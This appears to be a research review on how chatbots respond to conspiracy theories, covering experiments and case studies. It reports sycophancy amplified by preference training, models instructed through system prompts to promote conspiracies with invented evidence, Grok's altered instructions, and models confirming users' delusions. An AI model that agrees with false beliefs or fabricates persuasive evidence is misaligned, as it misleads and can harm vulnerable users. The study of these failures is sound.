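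Changes in failure rates over time are harder to interpret. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard found that chatbots spread false information twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. Over that year, developers had made them decline fewer questions and given many of them web search. A chatbot that declines to answer repeats no falsehoods, so refusals may partly explain the earlier, lower rate. The rate also did not rise for every company. Euronews (2025) reports that it stayed at 37% for the French company Mistral.

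### Stated beliefs

Concern about stated beliefs goes back to GPT-3. In *Reliability Check*, Khatun and Brown (2023) tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired, on 1,268 statements using four wordings. One asked "Is this true?" and another put "I think" before the statement and "Do you think I am right?" after it. Khatun said in the University of Waterloo's *Large language models validate misinformation, research finds* that "I think" made the model more likely to agree, even with false statements.

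The paper's results for conspiracy theories are more reassuring. For 162 of these statements, the sources specified whether they were true. The model's yes-or-no answer was wrong for 12 of them after "Is this true?" and for 6 after "I think". Its longer answers to the "I think" wording were generally agreeable but still mostly rejected conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which Khatun and Brown attribute to preference training.

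Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, compared the effects of a stated belief and an instruction on newer models. They wrote a pair of opposing belief statements for each of ten topics, such as "I personally believe that gravity causes objects to fall toward Earth" and a version that denies it. In one condition, they stated the belief in the prompt and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. In the other, they also told the model to focus on reasons that supported the user's view, or on reasons that challenged it. They ran every prompt ten times.

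The design is balanced. A model that ignored the user's belief would give the same answer whichever side the user took, so it would agree with the user half the time and disagree half the time. Subtracting the second share from the first therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the belief decided the answer. The same subtraction works for the instruction. This is the result for each model, calculated from the shares that Adas and colleagues report:

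| Model | Answers decided by the user's stated belief | Answers decided by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 19% |
| Apertus 70B | 2% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −6% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% | 70% |

The negative figure means Llama disagreed with users slightly more often than it agreed. On average across the six models, the stated belief determined about 5% of answers and the instruction about 47%. For the models with a reasoning setting, more time to reason made no systematic difference.

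The instruction's effect is worrying because the prompt asked models only for one-sided reasons, not for a different verdict. A model could have listed the best arguments against gravity and still answered that gravity makes things fall, but the request often changed the answer too. On the gravity question, models followed the instruction 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a model that ignored it.

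Some of these changes were excusable, because several models that denied that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees cited curved surfaces, where the sum differs. None of the ten topics was a conspiracy theory, and the closest was the denial that humans are the main cause of climate change. The study therefore suggests how stated beliefs might affect answers about chemtrails but doesn't measure that effect. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and most now have successors.

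### Identities and beliefs in a system prompt

A system prompt can give the model a point of view instead of reporting the user's. Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, tested this with 126 items from surveys that psychologists use to measure a conspiracy mindset, a general readiness to believe in secret plots. Four models with downloadable weights (Gemma 3 27B, a version of it without safeguards, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B) rated their agreement with the items from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

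With no added point of view, the models agreed moderately that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8 on average) and disagreed with claims about UFOs (2.2). The items behind the first figure are hardly fringe. One is that many very important things happen in the world that the public never hears about. The models averaged 3.9 on that item, and people in an earlier study averaged 4.1, after conversion to the same scale.

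The researchers then described a person's age, sex, race, wealth and politics, and asked the models to predict that person's answers. The predictions were closer to neutral than the models' own answers, so they showed more agreement with conspiracy items that a model had disagreed with when answering for itself. This is a weak form of movement towards a theory, because a model can predict a person's answer without endorsing it. The models also associated older people with conspiracy beliefs, which research on real people doesn't support.

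Adding beliefs had a much larger effect. Corso and colleagues put survey items from one theme into the system prompt as the respondent's beliefs, then asked about the same theme or another one. Average agreement rose above 4.5 on all five conspiracy themes, while answers to unrelated control questions barely changed. A few statements about secret groups changed the answers about science and UFOs.

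We would expect this pattern from the mixture of sources, since people who hold one of these beliefs often hold the others. The study doesn't show that the models' safeguards broke, and Corso and colleagues accept that adopting a given profile is ordinary instruction-following. They object that the models refuse to take on openly racist views far more readily than conspiratorial ones. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A sociologist simulating survey respondents needs the model to adopt the profile, but the same profile behind a public chatbot would mislead people who never saw it.

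### Instructions to write or argue for a theory

In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested a mild instruction by asking six models to make 100 pieces of text sound more journalistic. Fifty were excerpts from conspiracy articles, and 50 were false claims on similar topics from a fact-checking dataset. The models complied without resistance for 40.3% of the conspiracy excerpts and 19.7% of the false claims. GPT-4o refused to edit only 3 of the 50 conspiracy excerpts.

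Bates and colleagues conclude that conspiratorial reasoning gets past safeguards that catch plain falsehoods. They may be right, but the two kinds of text also differ in form. A short false claim is easy to recognise, while a conspiratorial excerpt mixes suspicion, sarcasm and opinion, much of which can't be checked. Rewriting a text is also different from asserting it. All six models are now at least a generation old.

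In the most thorough experiments, models were instructed to persuade people sincerely. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 US adults for four experiments. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then exchanged messages with a model whose system prompt instructed it to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

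In three of the experiments, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. The other experiment used the standard GPT-4o and instead told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table gives the results for models told to argue for the theory. A claim counted as false if a fact-checking model with web access scored it below 40 out of 100.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
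|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained to drop its safeguards. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, it raised belief by about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against one (12.1 points). The second experiment, with 814 participants, used the ordinary GPT-4o and had almost the same results, so OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference on this task.

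One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. After GPT-4o gave them fabricated evidence, their confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99. A second conversation, in which another copy of the model corrected the false claims and explained contrails, brought it down to 10. On average, the corrections left participants in the first two experiments believing the theory less than they had at the start. But everyone got the correction straight away, which doesn't usually happen with misinformation.

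The one-sentence accuracy instruction, tested on 818 people, cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the arguments against conspiracy theories about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which GPT-4o stopped promoting the theory and, because it had to stick to accurate facts, often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o still raised belief by arranging true statements misleadingly, so the instruction is only a partial safeguard. The researchers treat this experiment as exploratory because they did not preregister it.

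In the last experiment, 1,272 participants talked to one of four newer models. Claude, Grok and Gemini complied nearly every time. Claude changed minds the most, even though its share of false claims was less than half of Grok's or Gemini's, so outright falsehood can't fully explain why these conversations persuade.

When instructed to convince people of a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, declined in 15.6%, and tried to promote it in about a fifth. The description in the paper's summary, that it almost entirely refused, is therefore slightly too strong. Overall, people assigned to GPT-5.2 with these instructions believed the theory less afterwards.

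Participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically clear. People seem more careful about what they tell others than about what they come to suspect privately.

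The experiments measure what happens when somebody sets out to mislead. They don't show how often a chatbot promotes a theory unprompted, and the sample included no firm believers or firm sceptics. Developers have since released newer versions of all the models. Newer training in general can't explain the contrast with GPT-5.2, because Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 date from about the same time.

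### Why refusing an instruction differs from resisting a cue

A model resists a cue if it gives the same facts however the user words the question. It refuses an instruction if it declines an explicit request in the prompt. Training can produce either ability without the other.

In the experiment by Adas and colleagues, a user's stated belief determined only about 8% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. But when Costello and colleagues told the model to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to in 88% of conversations, and most of its claims were false. (Google upgraded the model to version 3.1 partway through their study.) Preference training may explain both results, if it taught the model that a user's beliefs are poor evidence about the world and that it should do what the system prompt asks. Better instruction-following can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories when told to.

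A model could refuse every request to argue that chemtrails exist and still answer the question "Why are chemtrails so harmful?" as if they did, because the question doesn't ask it to argue for the theory. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model will challenge a loaded premise.

The two abilities also have different drawbacks. A model loses almost nothing by keeping its facts constant when a user's wording changes, but refusing instructions can block legitimate work, such as the novelist's monologue or an app that lets students practise debating. In the experiments on persuasion, the instruction came from a system prompt that participants couldn't see, so obeying it meant deceiving them. A sensible rule about refusals has to depend on who will read the argument and what they know about its purpose, which a model can't determine from the words "argue that this theory is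 true" alone.

The prompt asked GPT-5.2 to defend a theory and also let it make up evidence, and either could have caused the refusals. Repeating the experiment but asking it to defend the theory using only real evidence would help to separate the two.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

On 14 May 2025, a changed instruction led Grok to start bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Nothing in that question pointed to politics, so the user's wording can't explain the reply.

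xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which it said had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and that it had reversed the change and would add further checks. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI did not make clear whether the same change was responsible. The system prompts later appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

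In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed a directive from Grok's instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to the instructions appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content from its training data.

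The evidence for what caused the May episode is fairly good, since the company named the cause and the odd replies stopped within hours. But the explanation comes from the company itself, which blamed a rogue change. For July, the order of events suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because other parts of the system could have changed at the same time. Both episodes affected users who had done nothing to invite the problem. Unlike a leading question, which affects the answer to one user, a line in the system prompt can affect everyone's answers at once.

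### The model, the cue or the topic

The largest difference in these studies is between a cue, such as a stated belief, and an instruction. Across the same six models and ten topics, a stated belief determined about 5% of answers and an instruction about 47%. When a question presupposed a conspiracy theory, older chatbots corrected the theory more often, but by a few percentage points at most.

The choice of model matters most when the prompt is an instruction. The same request to promote a conspiracy theory succeeded in 21% of conversations with GPT-5.2 and 97% with Claude Opus 4.6, and the share of false claims varied even more. A company deploying a public chatbot would learn more from testing its chosen model with a hostile system prompt than from an industry average.

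For ordinary questions, which chatbot is used and the topic both matter more than the wording, but it's hard to tell which of the two matters most. The audit of nine theories found large differences between chatbots and between theories, though most of the chatbots countered most of the theories, with Kennedy's assassination as the main exception. In the study of beliefs and instructions, the rate at which models followed an instruction varied about as much across models (59% to 84%) as across topics (63% to 84%).

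The finding about wording is encouraging, but it rests on weaker evidence than the finding about instructions. That evidence is mainly a 2024 audit of famous theories and a study that included no conspiracy theories. NPR and NewsGuard tested much newer products with both neutral and leading questions, but their three-quarters figure combines the results for both. None of these studies tested a framing that avoids the theory's usual vocabulary, such as the question about which agency pays for the aerosol programme.

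The tests of wording also used only a single question or a short series of scripted ones. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that a committed believer would probably keep asking until the chatbot gave answers they liked better. Their audit did not simulate such a user.

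## Why preference training can also reward agreeing with a fringe user

When a believer argues with a chatbot about chemtrails, his beliefs become part of the prompt, and raters judge each answer together with its prompt. If raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's stated beliefs, the highest-scoring answer to a believer may be one that agrees with him, even though the highest-scoring answer to a neutral question says the trails are ice crystals. Agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Preference training can therefore teach a model to give the ice-crystal explanation firmly by default but abandon it when a believer asks.

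### Accuracy against agreement

As a simple model, split the reward into a part for accuracy and a part for agreeing with what the user has said:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{accuracy}}(x,y) + r_{\text{agreement}}(x,y)$$

Suppose an answer that explains aircraft trails as contrails scores 1 point more for accuracy than one that attributes them to chemicals. If the prompt states no belief, neither answer gains points for agreement, so the accurate answer leads by 1. If the prompt says the user believes the trails are chemicals, the chemical answer gains points for agreement. The accurate answer still leads by 0.2 if that gain is 0.8, but trails by 0.2 if it is 1.2. The table shows how often the trained model would give the accurate answer if the reference model were equally likely to give either.

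| Prompt | Lead of the accurate answer | Judges who choose it | Trained model, β = 0.1 | Trained model, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1.0 | 73% | 99.995% | over 99.9999% |
| Believer, agreement worth 0.8 | 0.2 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| Believer, agreement worth 1.2 | −0.2 | 45% | 12% | under 0.0001% |

The sign of the difference determines which answer is more likely, and a small β makes that answer nearly certain even when the difference is small. Between the last two rows, the share of judges who choose the accurate answer falls by only ten points, but at β = 0.01 the model goes from almost always correcting believers to almost never doing so. The answer to the neutral question doesn't change, so a developer who tested only neutral questions would miss the problem.

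The advantage of being accurate depends on what raters know. If they can't tell which answer is right, that advantage shrinks towards zero, and even a slight preference for agreement decides which answer they choose.

### How a lean among raters reaches the model

Real models choose among a great many answers, some of which agree with the user and some of which don't. Let a be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much training changes that share. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse of this one), the result is:

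$$\text{change in } a = \frac{a\,(1-a)\,\big(M_{\text{agree}} - M_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Each M is the average of exp(reward/β) over either the agreeing or the correcting answers, and Z(x) is the same normalising number as before. If the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, a(1−a) is close to zero, so training usually increases agreement only slightly.

Because of the exponential, rare answers with high scores can have a large effect on M. Suppose that 99% of the agreeing answers score half a point below every correction, but the most charming 1% score a full point above. Agreeing answers are clearly worse on average, but at β = 0.1, M is about 220 times as large for agreement as for correction. A model that started out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 99.5% of the time.

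To measure how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. A model then wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

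The usual explanation for these scores is that human raters like agreement. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, graded answers in three preference datasets for how far they validated the user, and found only a weak preference for validating answers. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for validating answers came from cases where the user was right.

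These numbers are evidence against the idea that raters simply want flattery. But excluding ties, the HH-RLHF raters favoured the more validating answer by about 59 to 41. If the answers had differed in nothing else, training at β = 0.1 would have raised that answer's share to 97%. Real answers differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these preferences, so the 97% figure illustrates the amplification but isn't an estimate of it.

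Who does the rating probably affects how much agreement is rewarded. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that raters who wrote the prompt will reward agreement more, because they may share the misconception in it. On invalid claims about moral and personal matters, Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, leaned towards validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment leaned slightly against it. This fits the conjecture, although the two datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

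### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI first attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

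In the simple model above, a new reward of this kind could raise the agreement advantage from 0.8 to 1.2 without anyone deciding that agreement should take priority. OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its reward signals and describes its explanation as an early assessment of several changes that each looked beneficial alone. The thumbs ratings are therefore a likely cause, but their effect hasn't been separated from that of the other changes.

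Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures such as thumbs ratings, which favour an agreeable model for the same reason that the reward did. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because the numbers were positive. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to treating personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

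### Sycophancy, register and role-play

A model may go along with a user's fringe belief for reasons other than sycophancy. The user's vocabulary may have made the model more likely to write like a believer, as it would with a base model. The model may be treating the conversation as fiction. Or it may be counting the user's claim as evidence, as a driver would if a stranger said the road ahead was closed.

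Attributing the belief to somebody else helps separate these explanations. "My neighbour says they put aluminium in chemtrails" keeps the believers' vocabulary but doesn't present the belief as the user's. If training has taught the model to agree with users, the neighbour's belief should affect its answer much less than the user's own would. If the vocabulary is responsible, the effects should be similar. Role-play needs a different test, such as asking the model to leave the story aside and say what the trails are made of.

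Two studies from 2025 found that the user's own belief sways models more than a third party's does. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, beliefs stated in the first person produced 13.6% more sycophancy, on average across seven models, than beliefs stated in the third person. *BASIL* reports that a third party's belief shifted models' estimates much less than the user's did.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a fuller version of the test on two versions of GPT-5.6 and on the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 5. They took hard multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a friend, but far more often when it came from a credible source, such as a textbook. When the user and a more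 trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see their answers or that only a private grader would, and that their scores depended on correctness alone. The user's mistake had about the same effect in both conditions, although separate checks showed that the models understood the difference. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that factual sycophancy comes mainly from giving a user's claim too much weight as evidence, rather than from seeking approval.

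This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to whoever would read them, but weaker evidence about where the habit of agreeing came from. Raters could have repeatedly rewarded agreement without the models learning to distinguish between readers, and the resulting habit would persist even when only a private grader read the answers.

Studies of base models give more direct evidence of where sycophancy originates, but the early ones disagreed. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before preference training, and that preference training neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested and pointed to preference data as a cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues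 tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models to finished assistants, and explained part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours.

Every base model tested deferred to claims that appeared in the prompt before it answered, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable speaker's. We would expect this from text prediction, since professors' statements about their subject are usually right in the corpus.

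The other behaviour is dropping an answer when the user objects. Base models largely kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with later training dropped its answers more often than its base model did. When the objection also named an alternative, most of these models dropped firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This looks much more like compliance than weighing evidence, which would lead a model to drop loosely held answers more often. This later training includes instruction examples as well as preferences, so preferences may not be the whole cause.

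### Measurements on current models

By September 2026, language models were still sycophantic by at least one measure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presented 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with people's decisions and initial leanings. Every model gave more considerations for the person's leaning than against it, and newer models were no better or worse on average. Some of that support was presumably warranted, since people often lean towards a sensible choice.

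On factual questions, a user's opinion sways a model much more when the model is unsure of the answer. Stated beliefs had little effect in Adas and colleagues' tests, but those included topics as settled as gravity. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sorted its test cases by how consistently each model answered them without prompting from a user. Across ten models, a fairly confident user opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger where the model's own answers split nearly evenly than where they were consistent. Claude Opus 5 did not shift at any level of uncertainty, while Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 17.5 points even on the consistent cases. Most models should therefore be fairly hard to sway on a famous theory such as chemtrails, and much easier to sway on an obscure or newly coined one.

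Remembering a user can also make a chatbot more likely to agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph user profile, followed by a message designed to invite undeserved agreement. When the profile matched the user sending the message, undeserved agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

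*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that tests with personas can confuse sycophancy with personalisation, such as not suggesting a chicken recipe to a vegan. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid much of this problem by labelling each claim for validity, so that agreeing with a sound claim doesn't count as a failure. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that almost any information about a user tends to increase agreement, whereas mirroring the user's worldview requires context that reveals it, such as a stored note that the user believes in chemtrails.

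### Delusional users

A user's delusion puts more pressure on a model than a single mistaken sentence does, because the false premise runs through the whole conversation. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a model play 30 distressed users who believed, for example, that an AI was sentient or that they had received a spiritual revelation. They matched each of these conversations with one in which the user was equally distressed but not delusional.

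GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In the matching conversations without delusions, every model stayed below 6%, so the delusional framing, rather than the distress, caused the higher rates.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested how a long conversation history affects a model's responses. A researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier ChatGPT model. Five models then responded with none, part or all of that conversation as history. GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew.

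The researchers scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and the two did not consistently occur together. GPT-4o accepted delusional premises readily (2.13) but gave only mild praise (1.00). Grok 4.1 Fast seemed to respond to the genre of the prompt. It confirmed a haunting and prescribed a ritual when asked about a malevolent reflection. It rejected a declaration of love in a bare prompt but reciprocated once the researchers gave it a character's name and a shared past. This looks more like role-play than flattery, though either could harm a user in crisis.

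Role-play also appears in tests with real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed chats from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm, and had older and newer models write the next reply. The replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, 50% of the time for GPT-4o, 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.4. In its written reasoning, a Qwen model often justified harmful replies as creative writing or role-play, although the users had not asked for fiction.

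For GPT-5.4, an extra 100 messages of history raised the delusional rate by about 4 points, whereas its predecessor GPT-5.2 had improved with more history in the role-played conversation. The role-play followed one man's increasingly obvious crisis, which may have made the danger easier to recognise than in real chats. Moore and colleagues also chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so their rates don't describe ordinary use. (Long conversations can also move a model away from its Assistant persona, which is a separate mechanism.)

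Agreement from a chatbot can mislead even careful people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule but didn't account for the chatbot's tendency to agree. Within 100 rounds, more of these users became over 99% certain of a falsehood when the chatbot was more sycophantic. Some users of an impartial chatbot that made mistakes also became this certain, but fewer did.

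### Countermeasures and their effects

Developers can change what the judge rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing preference data so that it contains enough cases where the user is wrong, but they haven't tested this. They did test the effect of rubrics by training a small Llama model. One rubric for "social harmony", which a model had written without any mention of sycophancy, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 values chosen for their link to agreement, rubrics that emphasised the value led to undeserved agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that favoured its opposite. The effect was small but consistent, and still growing when training ended. Replacing human raters with a written standard therefore helps only if the standard doesn't indirectly reward agreement.

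A penalty for agreement is more direct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where the agreeing answer leads by 0.2, the penalty is 0.2. This only keeps sycophancy at the reference model's rate. If the reference model agreed with believers 89% of the time, the trained model still would. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. The penalty also has to apply only where the user is wrong, so training needs a way to identify those cases.

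Character training has the least evidence behind it. If developers can teach a model to be a candid character, it should disagree with believers in situations the training never covered. The clearest measured result, reported by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in 2026, is that training models for the opposite trait, warmth, can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This shows that character affects agreement, but not that training for candour would fix sycophancy. Anthropic trains its models for character, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 differ greatly in how easily users sway them.

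Instructions given at the time of use have mixed effects. Aquilina and colleagues told models to assess the user's distress before replying, and this did not reduce their confirmation of delusions. Telling them to assess whether the user was delusional and then plan a response did reduce it. But the models that most needed this instruction were also unreliable at recognising delusions.

### When the user knows more

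Some deference is right, because users often have information that a model lacks. Bayes' rule gives a rough standard for how much. Suppose a user is nine times more likely to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. A model that gave the opposite answer a 99% probability should still give it about 92% after hearing the claim. A model that started at only 60% should drop to about 14% and switch to the user's answer. So when users' claims have larger effects on uncertain questions, as in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, not all of the difference is sycophancy. Someone who believes in chemtrails would say they are real whether or not they were, so that claim should hardly change a model's answer.

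Reducing deference can also make a model reject correct suggestions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this with questions where the suggested answer was right half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 78% of cases and a credible source's in 98%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%, so the model that adopted users' suggestions least often also rejected most of the correct suggestions. System prompts against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also lowered the influence of credible sources.

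Sycophancy and learning from reliable sources also seem to share some of the same weights inside the network. In two small open models, the researchers took 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, out of billions, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general performance hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers searched separately for weights that supported learning from such sources, about a third were the same ones.

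Training models to base agreement on what the user is in a position to know would be better than training them to agree less. People are usually the best authority on their own aims, their work and what they saw, but not on the cause of what they saw. A pilot who writes that he sprayed the valley on Tuesday is probably describing his job, so a model would be wrong to respond by explaining that contrails are ice crystals.

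## Whether training removes the fringe voice or only makes it rare

A chatbot that no longer talks like a believer in chemtrails may have lost the ability, or may just do so very rarely. The exact solution for preference training settles part of this question. Its factor exp(reward/β) is never zero when rewards are finite and β is positive, so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability.

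That probability can be tiny. Suppose 3% of the reference model's answers to the neutral question about white trails are in a fringe voice, and every mainstream answer scores 1.03 points higher than every fringe one. With that lead, judges choose the mainstream answer in about 74% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, training cuts the fringe share to about one in a million.

Whether a one-in-a-million chance of a fringe voice is safe depends on how much cues raise it. The table compares two models that both start with that chance. In one, each independent cue still multiplies the odds of a fringe voice by 60, as in the earlier example of a base model. In the other, training has cut that multiplier to 1.5.

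| Cues in the prompt | Fringe voice, ratio 60 | Fringe voice, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| One | 60 in a million | 1.5 in a million |
| Two | 0.4% | 2.3 in a million |
| Three | 18% | 3.4 in a million |
| Four | 93% | 5.1 in a million |

A tester would need about three million answers to the neutral question from either model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in the fringe voice, but a few answers to the four-cue prompt would be enough to tell the models apart.

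### Starting odds or cue ratios

The exact solution applies to each prompt separately, so it also determines the trained model's cue ratios. Let Δ₀ be the mainstream answer's lead in reward after a neutral prompt, and Δ_c its lead after the same prompt with a cue c added. Dividing the trained model's odds with the cue by its odds without the cue gives:

$$L_{\text{trained}}(c) = L_{\text{ref}}(c)\; e^{-(\Delta_c - \Delta_0)/\beta}$$

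Here L is the cue's likelihood ratio in each model. If judges prefer the mainstream answer by the same margin however the question is worded, the exponent is zero, the ratio stays at 60, and training changes only the starting odds.

To cut each cue's ratio from 60 to 1.5 at β = 0.1, the cue has to widen the mainstream answer's lead by about 0.37. Four cues would widen the lead from 1.03 to about 2.5, so judges who choose the mainstream answer 74% of the time after a neutral question would have to choose it 92% of the time after a heavily slanted one. A grader with a written rule about false premises might well be stricter in this way. Raters who like answers that agree with the user would have the opposite effect, and if a cue narrows the lead by just 0.1, its ratio rises to about 163.

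Real models may do better than this calculation suggests. The reference model has already learned from dialogues that the person asking and the Assistant are different characters, so its ratios may be far below 60 before preference training starts. A network also generalises from its training prompts instead of reaching the optimum for each one separately, and only experiments can show what happens to the ratios.

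Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this question in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by measuring how models respond as the number of examples in a prompt grows. They described the response as Bayesian updating. Their formula has separate terms for the initial probability of each behaviour and for how well the model predicts the text associated with it. These correspond roughly to starting odds and cue ratios.

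The researchers first trained small networks on artificial documents from five hidden sources, then trained them further to favour one source. Modest amounts of supervised training strongly changed the initial probability of each source but had little effect on what the networks had learned about it. DPO changed more, and even made the networks worse at predicting the favoured source. They then compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction training had lowered the initial probability of unwanted behaviours, but the behaviours still returned when the prompt contained enough examples.

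This looks like the column with a ratio of 60, but the comparison calls for caution. Formulas with no Bayesian assumptions fitted the data about as well, so dividing the results into initial probability and knowledge is only one way to describe them. The prompts also contained examples of the behaviour itself, which are much stronger evidence than a questioner's choice of words, so a model that changes easily when shown examples might still be hard to change with vocabulary.

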